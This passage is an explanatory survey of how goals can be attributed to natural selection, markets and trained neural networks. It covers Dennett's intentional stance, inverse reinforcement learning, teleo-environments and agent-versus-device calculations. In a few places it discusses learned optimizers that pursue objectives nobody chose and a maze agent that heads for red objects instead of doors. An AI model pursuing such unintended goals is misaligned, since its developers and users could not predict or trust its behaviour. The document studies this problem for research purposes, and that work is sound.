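# Attributing goals to evolution, markets and trained networks that do not represent them explicitly

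## What it means for a process to have a goal it does not represent

Attributing a goal to something means explaining or predicting what it does by crediting it with an aim. We do this routinely with people, as when we say that someone walked to the kitchen because she wanted coffee. It is harder to justify for processes such as natural selection and markets, which reliably bring about outcomes that nothing inside them represents. Many trained neural networks may also be like this. Philosophers, biologists, economists and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether such processes have goals and, if they do, how anyone could find out what those goals are.

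The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a much-discussed example in "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1978). The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no line of the rival's code contained such a rule. The program kept explicit records of the board and the pieces, and its habit of bringing the queen out early emerged from its other computations.

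Dennett was reviewing a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the standard reply on Fodor's side, which separates rules from data. No computer can hold all its rules as data, since some have to be wired in. But the data they work on, such as the positions of the chess pieces, must be explicit symbols, or the rules would have nothing to operate on.

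A system represents a goal explicitly if it has an internal state that stands for the outcome it aims at and uses that state to choose its actions. If it behaves as though it were aiming at an outcome but has no such state, the goal is at most implicit.

Reading the source code does not settle which of these is the case. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, pointed out that a program can construct a goal while it runs. A rule to deploy the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances never mentions the queen, but if those circumstances arise in most openings, the running program will set itself the goal of deploying the queen, and the goal is explicit after all. Cummins found that case boring and went on to three others in which no such state ever exists:

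- The program considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and rates moves for aggressiveness by a standard that suits the middle game. Few opening moves pass, so it gets to the queen too soon.
- The program's tactics for controlling the centre are poor. Strong opponents exploit them until only a queen move can protect the knights. Here, Cummins remarked, the goal is really the opponent's.
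- The program executes an instruction to move the queen early but has no access to that instruction as something to reason about, much as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. (This departs from Dennett's story, since the code now does contain the rule.)

All three programs bring the queen out against strong players. They behave differently against weak ones, because a weak opponent will not exploit the poor tactics, while the built-in instruction works against any opponent. So "it thinks it should get its queen out early" can be a good description of all three programs when they play strong opponents, even though they will do different things against weaker ones.

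### Three processes

Natural selection happens wherever organisms vary, pass on some of their traits, and differ in how many descendants they leave. Traits that raise the number of descendants become more common. An organism's fitness is its expected number of descendants, and inclusive fitness adds its effect on the reproduction of relatives who carry the same genes. Over many generations, births and deaths alone make organisms look well designed for leaving descendants, though nothing in nature holds a description of fitness or checks organisms against it.

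In a market, when buyers want more of a good than sellers offer, the price tends to rise, which discourages some buyers and draws out more supply. A surplus pushes the price back down. A competitive price therefore tends towards the level at which supply and demand match, and nobody needs to know or care what that level is. Unlike natural selection, a market has parts with aims of their own. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives the example of a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. Whether the market has an aim beyond those of the people and firms in it is a separate question.

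The third process is the training of neural networks. A network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers choose a loss, a formula that gives a higher number the worse the network performs on the training examples. Gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the loss. Each step replaces the parameters w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, η is a small step size and ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word-fragment that actually came next.

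Programmers write the objective into the training program, but the finished network does not come with a copy. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training ends, what the network does no longer depends on that objective. Whether the network contains a goal of its own is a factual question about its internals. Sometimes it seems to contain at least a short-term one. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found an internal encoding of the next sub-task in a model that was writing code. When they copied this encoding into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same sub-task there.

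Two terms from decision theory let us discuss evolution, markets and trained networks together. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Doubling every utility and adding five does not change which policies rank highest. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that utilities are a notation for preferences, so two different functions can express the same goal.

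Finding a utility function that fits a system's behavior is too easy to count as evidence that the system has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

### What does the selecting, and what it leaves behind

People who argue about whether evolution has a goal often mean different things by "evolution". Some mean the selecting process, which keeps some variants and discards others, while others mean the organisms it produces. Training similarly produces the trained network, although gradient descent is only loosely a selecting process, because it repeatedly revises one network instead of selecting among a population.

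Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what something *is optimized* to do, which is its purpose, from what it *optimizes* for, which is its goal, if it has one. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because a human designer searched through possible tools for one that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness in people's ancestors, yet few people care how common their genes are, and some decide against having children. A finding about an optimization process therefore supports no conclusion about its product without an argument connecting the two.

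*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, draws a different distinction. Selection tries many candidates, gets a score for each, and delivers one at the end, so failures along the way waste only time. Control gets a single run. The typical example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors, some means of steering and only one trajectory, so each correction affects which corrections remain possible.

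The difference between selection and control matters when measuring how strongly a process optimizes. With selection, an observer can compare the winning candidate with one picked at random from the same pool. With control, the alternatives never happen, so the observer has to decide what would have happened otherwise. The observer may also have to guess the utility function, because a controller need not contain one.

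Natural selection and gradient descent are both selection on this account, while a thermostat is a controller. Markets do some of both, since price changes steer a single economy along a single course and bankruptcy weeds out firms. A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller because it has only one game to play, but it picks its moves by searching through many possibilities. Selection, in turn, very often produces controllers, as natural selection did with animals. Demski gave no formal definition and admitted to some remaining confusion. Natural selection is an especially awkward case because its trials take place in the living world rather than in a rehearsal beforehand.

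### A definition that requires a stored objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more narrowly than everyday usage does. A system counts only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar things for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. They insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and that behaviour alone cannot establish it. They defined it this way to single out the case where training produces a network that runs its own search for an objective that nobody chose.

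The definition leaves out a good deal. Suppose a network steers a small robot through mazes, reaching the exit from any starting point and recovering when somebody pushes the robot off course. Suppose also that the network only maps camera images to wheel turns, without comparing plans or representing the exit as the place to reach. By the definition, this network is not an optimizer, even though the robot reliably reaches the exit. As Demski observed, the definition excludes plants for the same reason, since they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent stored target.

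The definition requires both a stored objective and a search, and a system can have one without the other. A guided missile may track its target and model the target's motion, yet compute its course from a formula without searching. Natural selection searches on an enormous scale but stores no objective. Hubinger and colleagues still call evolution an optimizer, though they warn that the analogy fails when examined closely.

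How much this matters depends on whether danger requires search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Demski thought that a network without internal search might still push hard in a harmful direction, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal.

A loose definition of an optimizer is more useful here than the narrow one, which already rules out goals that a process does not represent. In the loose sense, an optimizer is any process whose results reliably score high on some measure from many different starting points. Natural selection and the maze network are both optimizers in this sense, which leaves open whether either has a goal.

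### Three tests in place of a definition

There is no generally accepted definition of a goal. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things still to be worked out, and in the meantime uses a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is "no established methodology" for attributing goals reliably. Abel and Ho say that a goal controls rational behaviour and combines with other goals and with new knowledge, but they decline to call these two features necessary and sufficient.

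In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to name a system's one true goal, but less of one for someone comparing two stated possibilities, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first, and watch what it does.

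The following tests provide such comparisons. Each takes a candidate goal, which is an outcome or utility function that someone proposes as the goal of a given system.

- **Prediction test.** Does assuming the candidate goal predict the behaviour better than a rival description without goals? The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.
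- **History test.** Did a selecting process keep the system, or a state in it, because it brought about the candidate goal? On one widely held view, a history of this kind is also what gives a heart the function of pumping blood.
- **Intervention test.** Would the system change its policy if its actions affected the candidate goal differently? Kenton and colleagues define agents causally along these lines, which rules out a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water, since the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

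Dennett's chess program shows that the tests can give different results. The goal "get the queen out early" predicts the program's moves well, at least against the usual opponents. It presumably fails the history test, because the habit was a weakness and nobody would have kept the program for it. For the intervention test, suppose a rule change left the queen shut in after the program's usual opening moves. A program with the goal would look for another way to get the queen out, whereas one that merely overrates aggressive moves would continue to do so.

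An observer who misses a system's goal, or attributes the wrong one to it, will be surprised by its behaviour in a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate expertly to the red objects. An observer who thought it had only learned maze-running habits would have expected it to flounder, and one who thought its goal was to reach doors would have expected it to go to a blue door. Its behaviour in training could not have shown whether it was pursuing doors or red objects, because the two coincided there.

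Inventing a goal for a system leads to false predictions. Levine's example is a thermostat whose output somebody has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. If the thermostat had the goal of warming the room, it would stop increasing the output once the room began to cool. Instead, each drop in temperature makes it increase the output, which cools the room further. Levine warns that AI systems trained on a numerical reward often do not seek reward, especially in conditions unlike those of their training, though it is easy to make the same mistake and assume that they do.

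## Choosing the system, the candidate goals and the rival explanation

Applying the three tests requires first deciding what the system is, which goals to consider, and which description without goals to compare them with. Each of these decisions can determine the result before anyone gathers evidence.

### Where the system ends

Levine's rewired thermostat keeps cooling a cold room for as long as it has power, so the thermostat alone does not adapt to keep the room warm. If we count the engineer who installed it as part of the system, then the system does adapt, because the engineer notices the cold and swaps the wires back.

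If developers reverse a trained network's reward after its parameters have stopped changing, the network carries on as before. If training is still running, its behaviour will probably change to suit the new reward. In a stock market, each trader is trying to make money, while the market as a whole tends towards a price that balances supply and demand. A trader who sells too cheaply fails at her own goal, but her sale may still help bring the price to that level.

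Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem is general. They start from a common definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in the light of that goal. An observer has to commit to something before judging any of these conditions, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame:

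- Separateness requires a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which for some activities is best counted as part of the person. With a learning program that contains a neural network, one can count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which.
- Being the source of an action requires a choice of causes to consider. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall moves, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Kenton and colleagues accept that their causal method for finding agents gives answers relative to the variables in the model.
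- Having a goal requires some way of setting aside silly ones. Otherwise a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.
- Adaptation requires a decision about which changes count. A fixed policy gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It adapts constantly if any change of output counts, and never if only a change in the policy itself counts.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which their examples don't fully support. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the purpose of a speed limit requires measuring a car's speed relative to the road. The purpose of an inquiry into goals will often determine the frame in the same way. A company about to release a network with fixed parameters needs to know how that network will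 behave. If it plans to keep training the network on what users do, it also needs to know how the network and the training process will behave together. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain.

### Goals that fit anything

A toy car with a bent axle that always turns left would get away from a wall but fall down the stairs if it were at the top of a staircase. The method that made the bottle cap a perfect maximizer gives the car a score of 1 for every left turn and 0 for everything else, so the car maximizes its score perfectly even when it falls down the stairs.

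In general, let R(s, a) = 1 if the system does a in situation s, and 0 otherwise. Maximising R is a trivial attribution, a goal that fits a system only because somebody defined it to fit whatever the system does. It predicts nothing, since nobody can write R down without already knowing the behaviour. If someone straightens the axle, the same method gives a new function that fits just as well.

Defining a goal as a range to stay within doesn't by itself rule out trivial goals. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a goal as a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A system is a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it and its surroundings stay in the good set forever. Observers choose the good set, and different observers may choose different ones. The definition even lets an observer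 choose exactly the states that the system was going to pass through anyway, in which case a rock lying in a field is regulating its position. But the system's behaviour still limits which goals an observer can attribute to it. Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, and nobody can interpret a thermostat that always brings a room to 20 °C as keeping it between 5 and 10 °C.

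AI researchers met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer from an agent's behavior what reward the agent is maximizing. Ng and Russell (2000) observed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions fit even when the agent's whole policy is known and assumed to be optimal. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all policies equally good.

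Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer a reward function under which the observed policy outscores the alternatives by as much as possible. That excludes the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. It wouldn't exclude the toy car's function if rewards can attach to actions, because left turns clearly outscore the alternatives under that function. The preference is a sensible rule of thumb, but the researchers supplied it themselves rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

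More experiments help with part of the problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward isn't constant, because an agent with no preferences may act exactly as one with preferences would. But varying the environment narrows down the other candidate rewards. For example, an agent that always walks to the same spot may want to be there or may be on its way to something beyond it. Putting a wall between the two will show which.

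### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is much harder if the agent may be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all its skill and bias. The agent's policy is π = p(R). The observer knows only π and must infer both p and R from it.

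Every game a strong chess player will ever play fits three different accounts of her. The natural one is that she wants to win and picks good moves, but she might instead want to lose and always pick the moves that serve that goal worst, or not care about the result and play from habit. Let p be a planner, which turns a reward function R into a policy p(R), and let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), the original policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

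Armstrong and Mindermann show that the odd accounts can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated, at least if an account's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the account on which the player wants to lose is about as simple as the natural one.

The account on which she doesn't care is one of the simplest possible. Applying p to R gives her policy π, so any account has to contain enough information to reconstruct π and can't be much shorter than a description of it. "She has no preferences and does π" adds only a few words to that description. The account on which she gets a reward for every move she actually makes is nearly as short.

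Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a human being would probably be far longer. People will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and a full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's complexity results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could devise a language in which the true account is a single character.

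People nonetheless guess one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Anyone testing a candidate goal therefore has to state how competent they assume the system is. If a robot fails to reach the exit of a maze, this is evidence against the goal of reaching the exit only if the robot was capable of finding the way.

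The goal we attribute to a system also depends on what we think it believes. When a dog sniffs at a cupboard, we assume that it wants food and infer that it thinks there is some inside. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this works because we can be fairly sure of an animal's basic drives. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so the same action fits many combinations of the two. Reducing the training loss is an obvious candidate goal, but it is so abstract that there is little reason to expect a model to have it as a psychological drive.

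### Inventing the world as well as the goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out mathematically how much of a system's behaviour an observer can explain by jointly adjusting the beliefs and goals attributed to it. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, including any randomness in its responses, but knows nothing about its insides.

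Their central idea is the teleo-environment, an imaginary world that receives the system's action at each step and sends back a sensor reading. It also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never sees. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. For a mouse, the teleo-environment might be a maze in which success happens when the mouse reaches some cheese. A teleo-environment describes both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve, and it need not resemble the real world. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy would have a higher probability of success in it.

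Every system has at least one such interpretation. The simplest example uses the "doom environment" from *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), where every policy has zero probability of success. All policies are therefore optimal there, just as they are under the zero reward.

A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one, so that we can work out exactly what the system will do from the attributed goal and beliefs. The second paper contains a proof that every deterministic system, meaning one that never acts randomly, has a teleo-environment that meets this requirement, and that no other system does.

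For a deterministic system, the proof constructs a test environment that sends random sensor readings, so that every situation can come up, and produces success with probability 3/4 at each step. If an action ever differs from the one the system would take, the environment permanently enters doom, where success is impossible. The system itself never triggers this, so its probability of still having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, and it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy might deviate before its first success, so its probability of succeeding is less than 1. For example, a policy that always deviates at the first move succeeds with probability 3/4, and one that always first deviates at the third move succeeds with probability 63/64.

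Consider a system that tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies. In any teleo-environment, its probability of success is the average of the two policies' probabilities. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from, so at least one of the policies does at least as well as the coin-tosser. The coin-tosser is therefore never the only optimal policy, though it may be one of several.

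This argument can fail when the system's abilities are limited. Suppose a driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. For a driver without memory, choosing at random with equal odds is therefore better than any other strategy, although it succeeds only a quarter of the time.

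McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as "in a sense" a no-go result: being optimal for some goal does not distinguish the behaviour of systems with goals from that of other systems. They think this casts doubt on attempts, including Bayesian ones, to tell agents from mere devices by behaviour alone.

Some attributions may still be better than others. If we use the testing environment to explain the toy car, we have to say the car believes that a single right turn ruins everything for ever. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent this way would rarely, if ever, be fruitful, and they call the lack of any method for ranking attributions a crucial gap in their framework.

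The construction also depends on knowing all of the behaviour in advance and being free to invent a world that fits it. Someone who names an outcome in the real world before putting the system in a new situation has neither advantage and can be wrong. The theorem also has no bearing on explicit representation, because attributing a teleo-environment to a system means only that it acts consistently with certain beliefs and a certain goal, whether or not it has internal states that represent them.

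### This cheese, any cheese or any food

Even sensible candidate goals come in narrower and broader versions, as with the mouse and its cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also state this problem in a general form, asking how we can distinguish a system directed towards a goal described by some list of conditions from one directed towards the same goal with one more condition added. A tennis player, for example, may want to win the match, or to win it in under an hour. Similarly, we can ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would still go for it if it could only eat the cheese later, and which part it would go for if somebody separated the cheese from its proteins.

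If a mouse walks once towards the only piece of cheese in a maze, its behaviour fits the goal of reaching that piece, any cheese or any food equally well. In each of the two trials below, the mouse sees another item nearby and the original piece of cheese further away.

| Candidate goal | Different cheese nearby | Bread nearby |
|---|---|---|
| This piece of cheese | Goes to the far item | Goes to the far item |
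| Any cheese | Goes to the near item | Goes to the far item |
| Any food | Goes to the near item | Goes to the near item |

The mouse would make a different pair of choices under each goal, so the two trials together distinguish all three. This assumes, among other things, that the mouse can tell the two cheeses apart and prefers a short walk to a long one.

Arghal and colleagues applied this approach to an agent built on a language model, changing its environment in controlled ways and giving it tasks with several goals. They found its behaviour robust to changes that left the task equally difficult. However, irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected what it did, which an observer would not have expected from the assigned goal alone.

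Rajcic and Søgaard can reply that the refinements never end. "Cheese" can be narrowed to "cream cheese" or "buffalo cheese", and no finite set of trials can test every distinction that language allows. But an investigator usually has a particular decision to make and needs to separate only the candidates that bear on it. If two descriptions imply the same action in every situation that could arise, choosing between them changes no prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions clearly and apply the measures in suitable settings.

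### The explanation without a goal

Almost any regular behaviour looks goal-directed if the only alternative considered is randomness. For example, a marble released anywhere in a smooth bowl ends up at the bottom. The hypothesis that it aims for the bottom predicts this far better than the hypothesis that it moves at random, but no better than the hypothesis that it rolls downhill. If the bowl has a deep dent in its side, the aiming hypothesis predicts less well than the rolling one, because a marble that rolls downhill will get stuck in the dent, whereas one that aimed for the bottom and could move by itself would climb out.

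An analyst can also choose a rival explanation that no goal could beat. All of a network's parameters and the arithmetic it performs are enough to calculate its outputs exactly, or their exact probabilities if it has a random element. If this showed that the network has no goals, a complete physical description of a human brain would presumably show that people have none either. McGregor and colleagues treat the mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, which can both be correct.

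*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses a critic who grants that it is useful to talk as if AI systems were agents but insists that they are "just mechanistic devices". The paper's reply is that, on Dennett's view, the usefulness of such talk is at least good evidence that they really are agents. This won't persuade a critic who rejects Dennett's view. It also doesn't specify what the talk has to be more useful than. It is easy to be more useful than a list of billions of parameters, which nobody can read.

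A fairer rival is a goal-free description about as short as the goal and based on the same information. For the thermostat, it might be "increases its output whenever the temperature drops". For a maze-running network, it might be a short list of habits, such as following the left-hand wall and turning towards anything red. The description must be specific enough that it and the candidate goal predict different behaviour in some situation, as happens with the thermostat's rule when somebody rewires the heater.

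Before applying any of the tests, an investigator should be able to answer these questions:

1. What is inside the system, and does it include whatever trained, designed or maintains it?
2. Which outcome is the candidate goal, stated without reference to the system's own actions and before seeing the behaviour that will test it?
3. What does the system supposedly know, and how good is it at getting what it wants?
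4. Which slightly narrower and broader goals matter for the decision at hand, and in what situation would each lead to a different action?
5. What is the best short description without a goal, and where do its predictions differ?
6. What result would count against the candidate?

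## Testing whether a goal predicts the behaviour

The most direct test of a proposed goal is whether it predicts the system's behaviour better than an explanation that doesn't involve a goal. The idea goes back to Dennett, and AI researchers have since turned it into formulas that give a probability or a score.

### Physical, design and intentional stances

A person who knew enough physics could use an alarm clock's materials and the forces acting on them to predict when it will ring. Most people instead look at when the alarm is set and assume that the clock will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls these methods the physical stance and the design stance. The design stance is reliable only while the clock works as designed. Predicting what it will do if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

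A predictor using the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Often this gives a shortlist of actions. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and the next move will probably be one of those.

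Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, because there is nothing more to having them. He also requires an attribution to provide predictive power that the predictor did not already have, which excludes trivial attributions. His example is a lectern said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and to want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but the predictor already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

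How much a goal adds to a prediction depends on what the predictor can already predict without it. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians might be such good physicists that they could calculate everything people do from the motions of particles, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat. This raises the question of whether people would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

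In Dennett's example, a woman answers the phone, repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her expects a car to arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and would find the human's success miraculous.

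Dennett concludes that Martians who predicted human behaviour from physics alone would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market will react the same way to all of them. Nobody has to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it predicts a given system's behaviour is an objective matter.

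### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a criterion for whether a pattern is real. He printed six rectangles of 900 dots, each made by a program that drew five black bars and then added varying amounts of random noise. Sending one picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender could instead transmit "ten black dots, ten white dots, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions. On this criterion, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

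If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 70 bits. If one in four is wrong, it takes about 725, so mentioning the bars still saves some bits. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes about 900 bits and mentioning the bars saves nothing.

The receiver needs a code that works for any picture, and a code that names every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. The sender therefore can't shorten the message by naming the pictures A to F and transmitting a single letter. Trivial goals, such as a utility function that rewards exactly what a system does, fail for much the same reason. Such a function only restates the system's behaviour, and takes at least as long to write down as the behaviour itself.

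Attributing a goal does save work in Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The rule determines the grid's future exactly, but calculating it involves trillions of cells and hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognizes the chess player can predict its move just by finding a good move for White. That prediction will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machinery, but it saves so much calculation that some errors are acceptable.

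A system's behaviour can fit a goal that the system does not store. Dennett thinks that a system shaped by selection can follow a sensible rule without containing any statement of it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A device description specifies directly which outputs follow which inputs. An agent description specifies a goal and leaves the observer to work out which outputs would serve it. They begin with three of Dennett's examples:

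- A falling stone follows a parabola. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly.
- A thermostat is on the borderline. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.
- The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. A device description of it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

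The Go network would not be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search. It still counts as an agent under the prediction test, which does not depend on how the network chooses its moves.

To put a number on the comparison, Orseau and colleagues record a system's inputs x and outputs y. Each device description d gives the outputs a probability d(y|x) and has a prior weight w_d. Each utility function u has a weight w_u and makes predictions through a policy π_u, which usually picks the best action for u. The weights within each group add up to 1. The two groups as a whole then give the outputs these probabilities:

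M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x)  for devices

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x)  for agents

If agents and devices each have a prior probability of 1/2, the halves cancel and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)).

The probability a description gives to a sequence of outputs is the product of the probabilities it gives to each step, based on the steps before it. A description therefore does well only if it keeps predicting well. A group of descriptions that could explain anything does badly because it has to spread its probability over too many possibilities.

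The experiments used a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves and then calculated which kind of description fitted them better. The devices could respond only to the triangle's last move and to what was in the square ahead (a wall, one of the four balloons or nothing). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) devices that never act randomly.

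The calculation also allows for noisy devices, and in effect fills in the table of responses as it goes. When a situation first comes up, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move the first two times, that move has probability 1/2 the third time, and 11/14 after ten identical responses.

The agents could want to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. An agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so nobody has to decide in advance how competent the agent is. If the triangle makes T moves in a row that are each the only best move for a goal, the sequence has probability 1/(T + 1) under that goal. For 20 moves this is 1/21, compared with about one in a trillion under random guessing.

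The table shows −ln of the probability each group gave to the triangle's moves. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, nearly 100,000 to 1 |
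| Turned whenever it came to a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, over 10 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect run to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a device that sees only one square ahead is unlikely to end up there.

The last two rows are less informative than they look. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals tested, so the fourth row shows only that the simple rule for turning predicts the triangle's moves better than wanting a balloon does. The triangle may still seem to want to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues suggest that this impression fades once somebody states the rule. In the random run, guessing every move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than either group managed. The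 formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because it allows no third possibility.

Agents also had better information than devices because they planned with a map of the whole grid. A fixed list of directions, such as "six squares right, then four up", might have predicted the run to the magenta balloon just as well. An experimenter would have to start the triangle somewhere else to tell a goal from a memorized route.

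In another run, the result depended on which agents the observer considered. The triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for the green one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change their goal, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the same moves gave odds of hundreds of trillions to one that it was an agent.

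It is similarly hard to decide what to count when measuring a description's complexity. "It wants to win at Go" is short, but anyone using it to make a prediction has to work out which moves are good. Suppose we weight each description by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and allow any computer program to count as a device. A planner with a goal attached is one such program, so the device description need exceed the agent description by at most the length of the planner. This limits the agent description's advantage, however long we observe the system.

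Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well. This creates the opposite problem: their agents' planning is not penalised, so almost everything might be classified as an agent. They suggest handicapping agents to compensate, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. They acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective, and they describe their definition of agency as relative in the paper's subtitle.

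### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a particular goal predicts a system's behaviour, compared with chance. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. The candidate goal is a utility function U that gives 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

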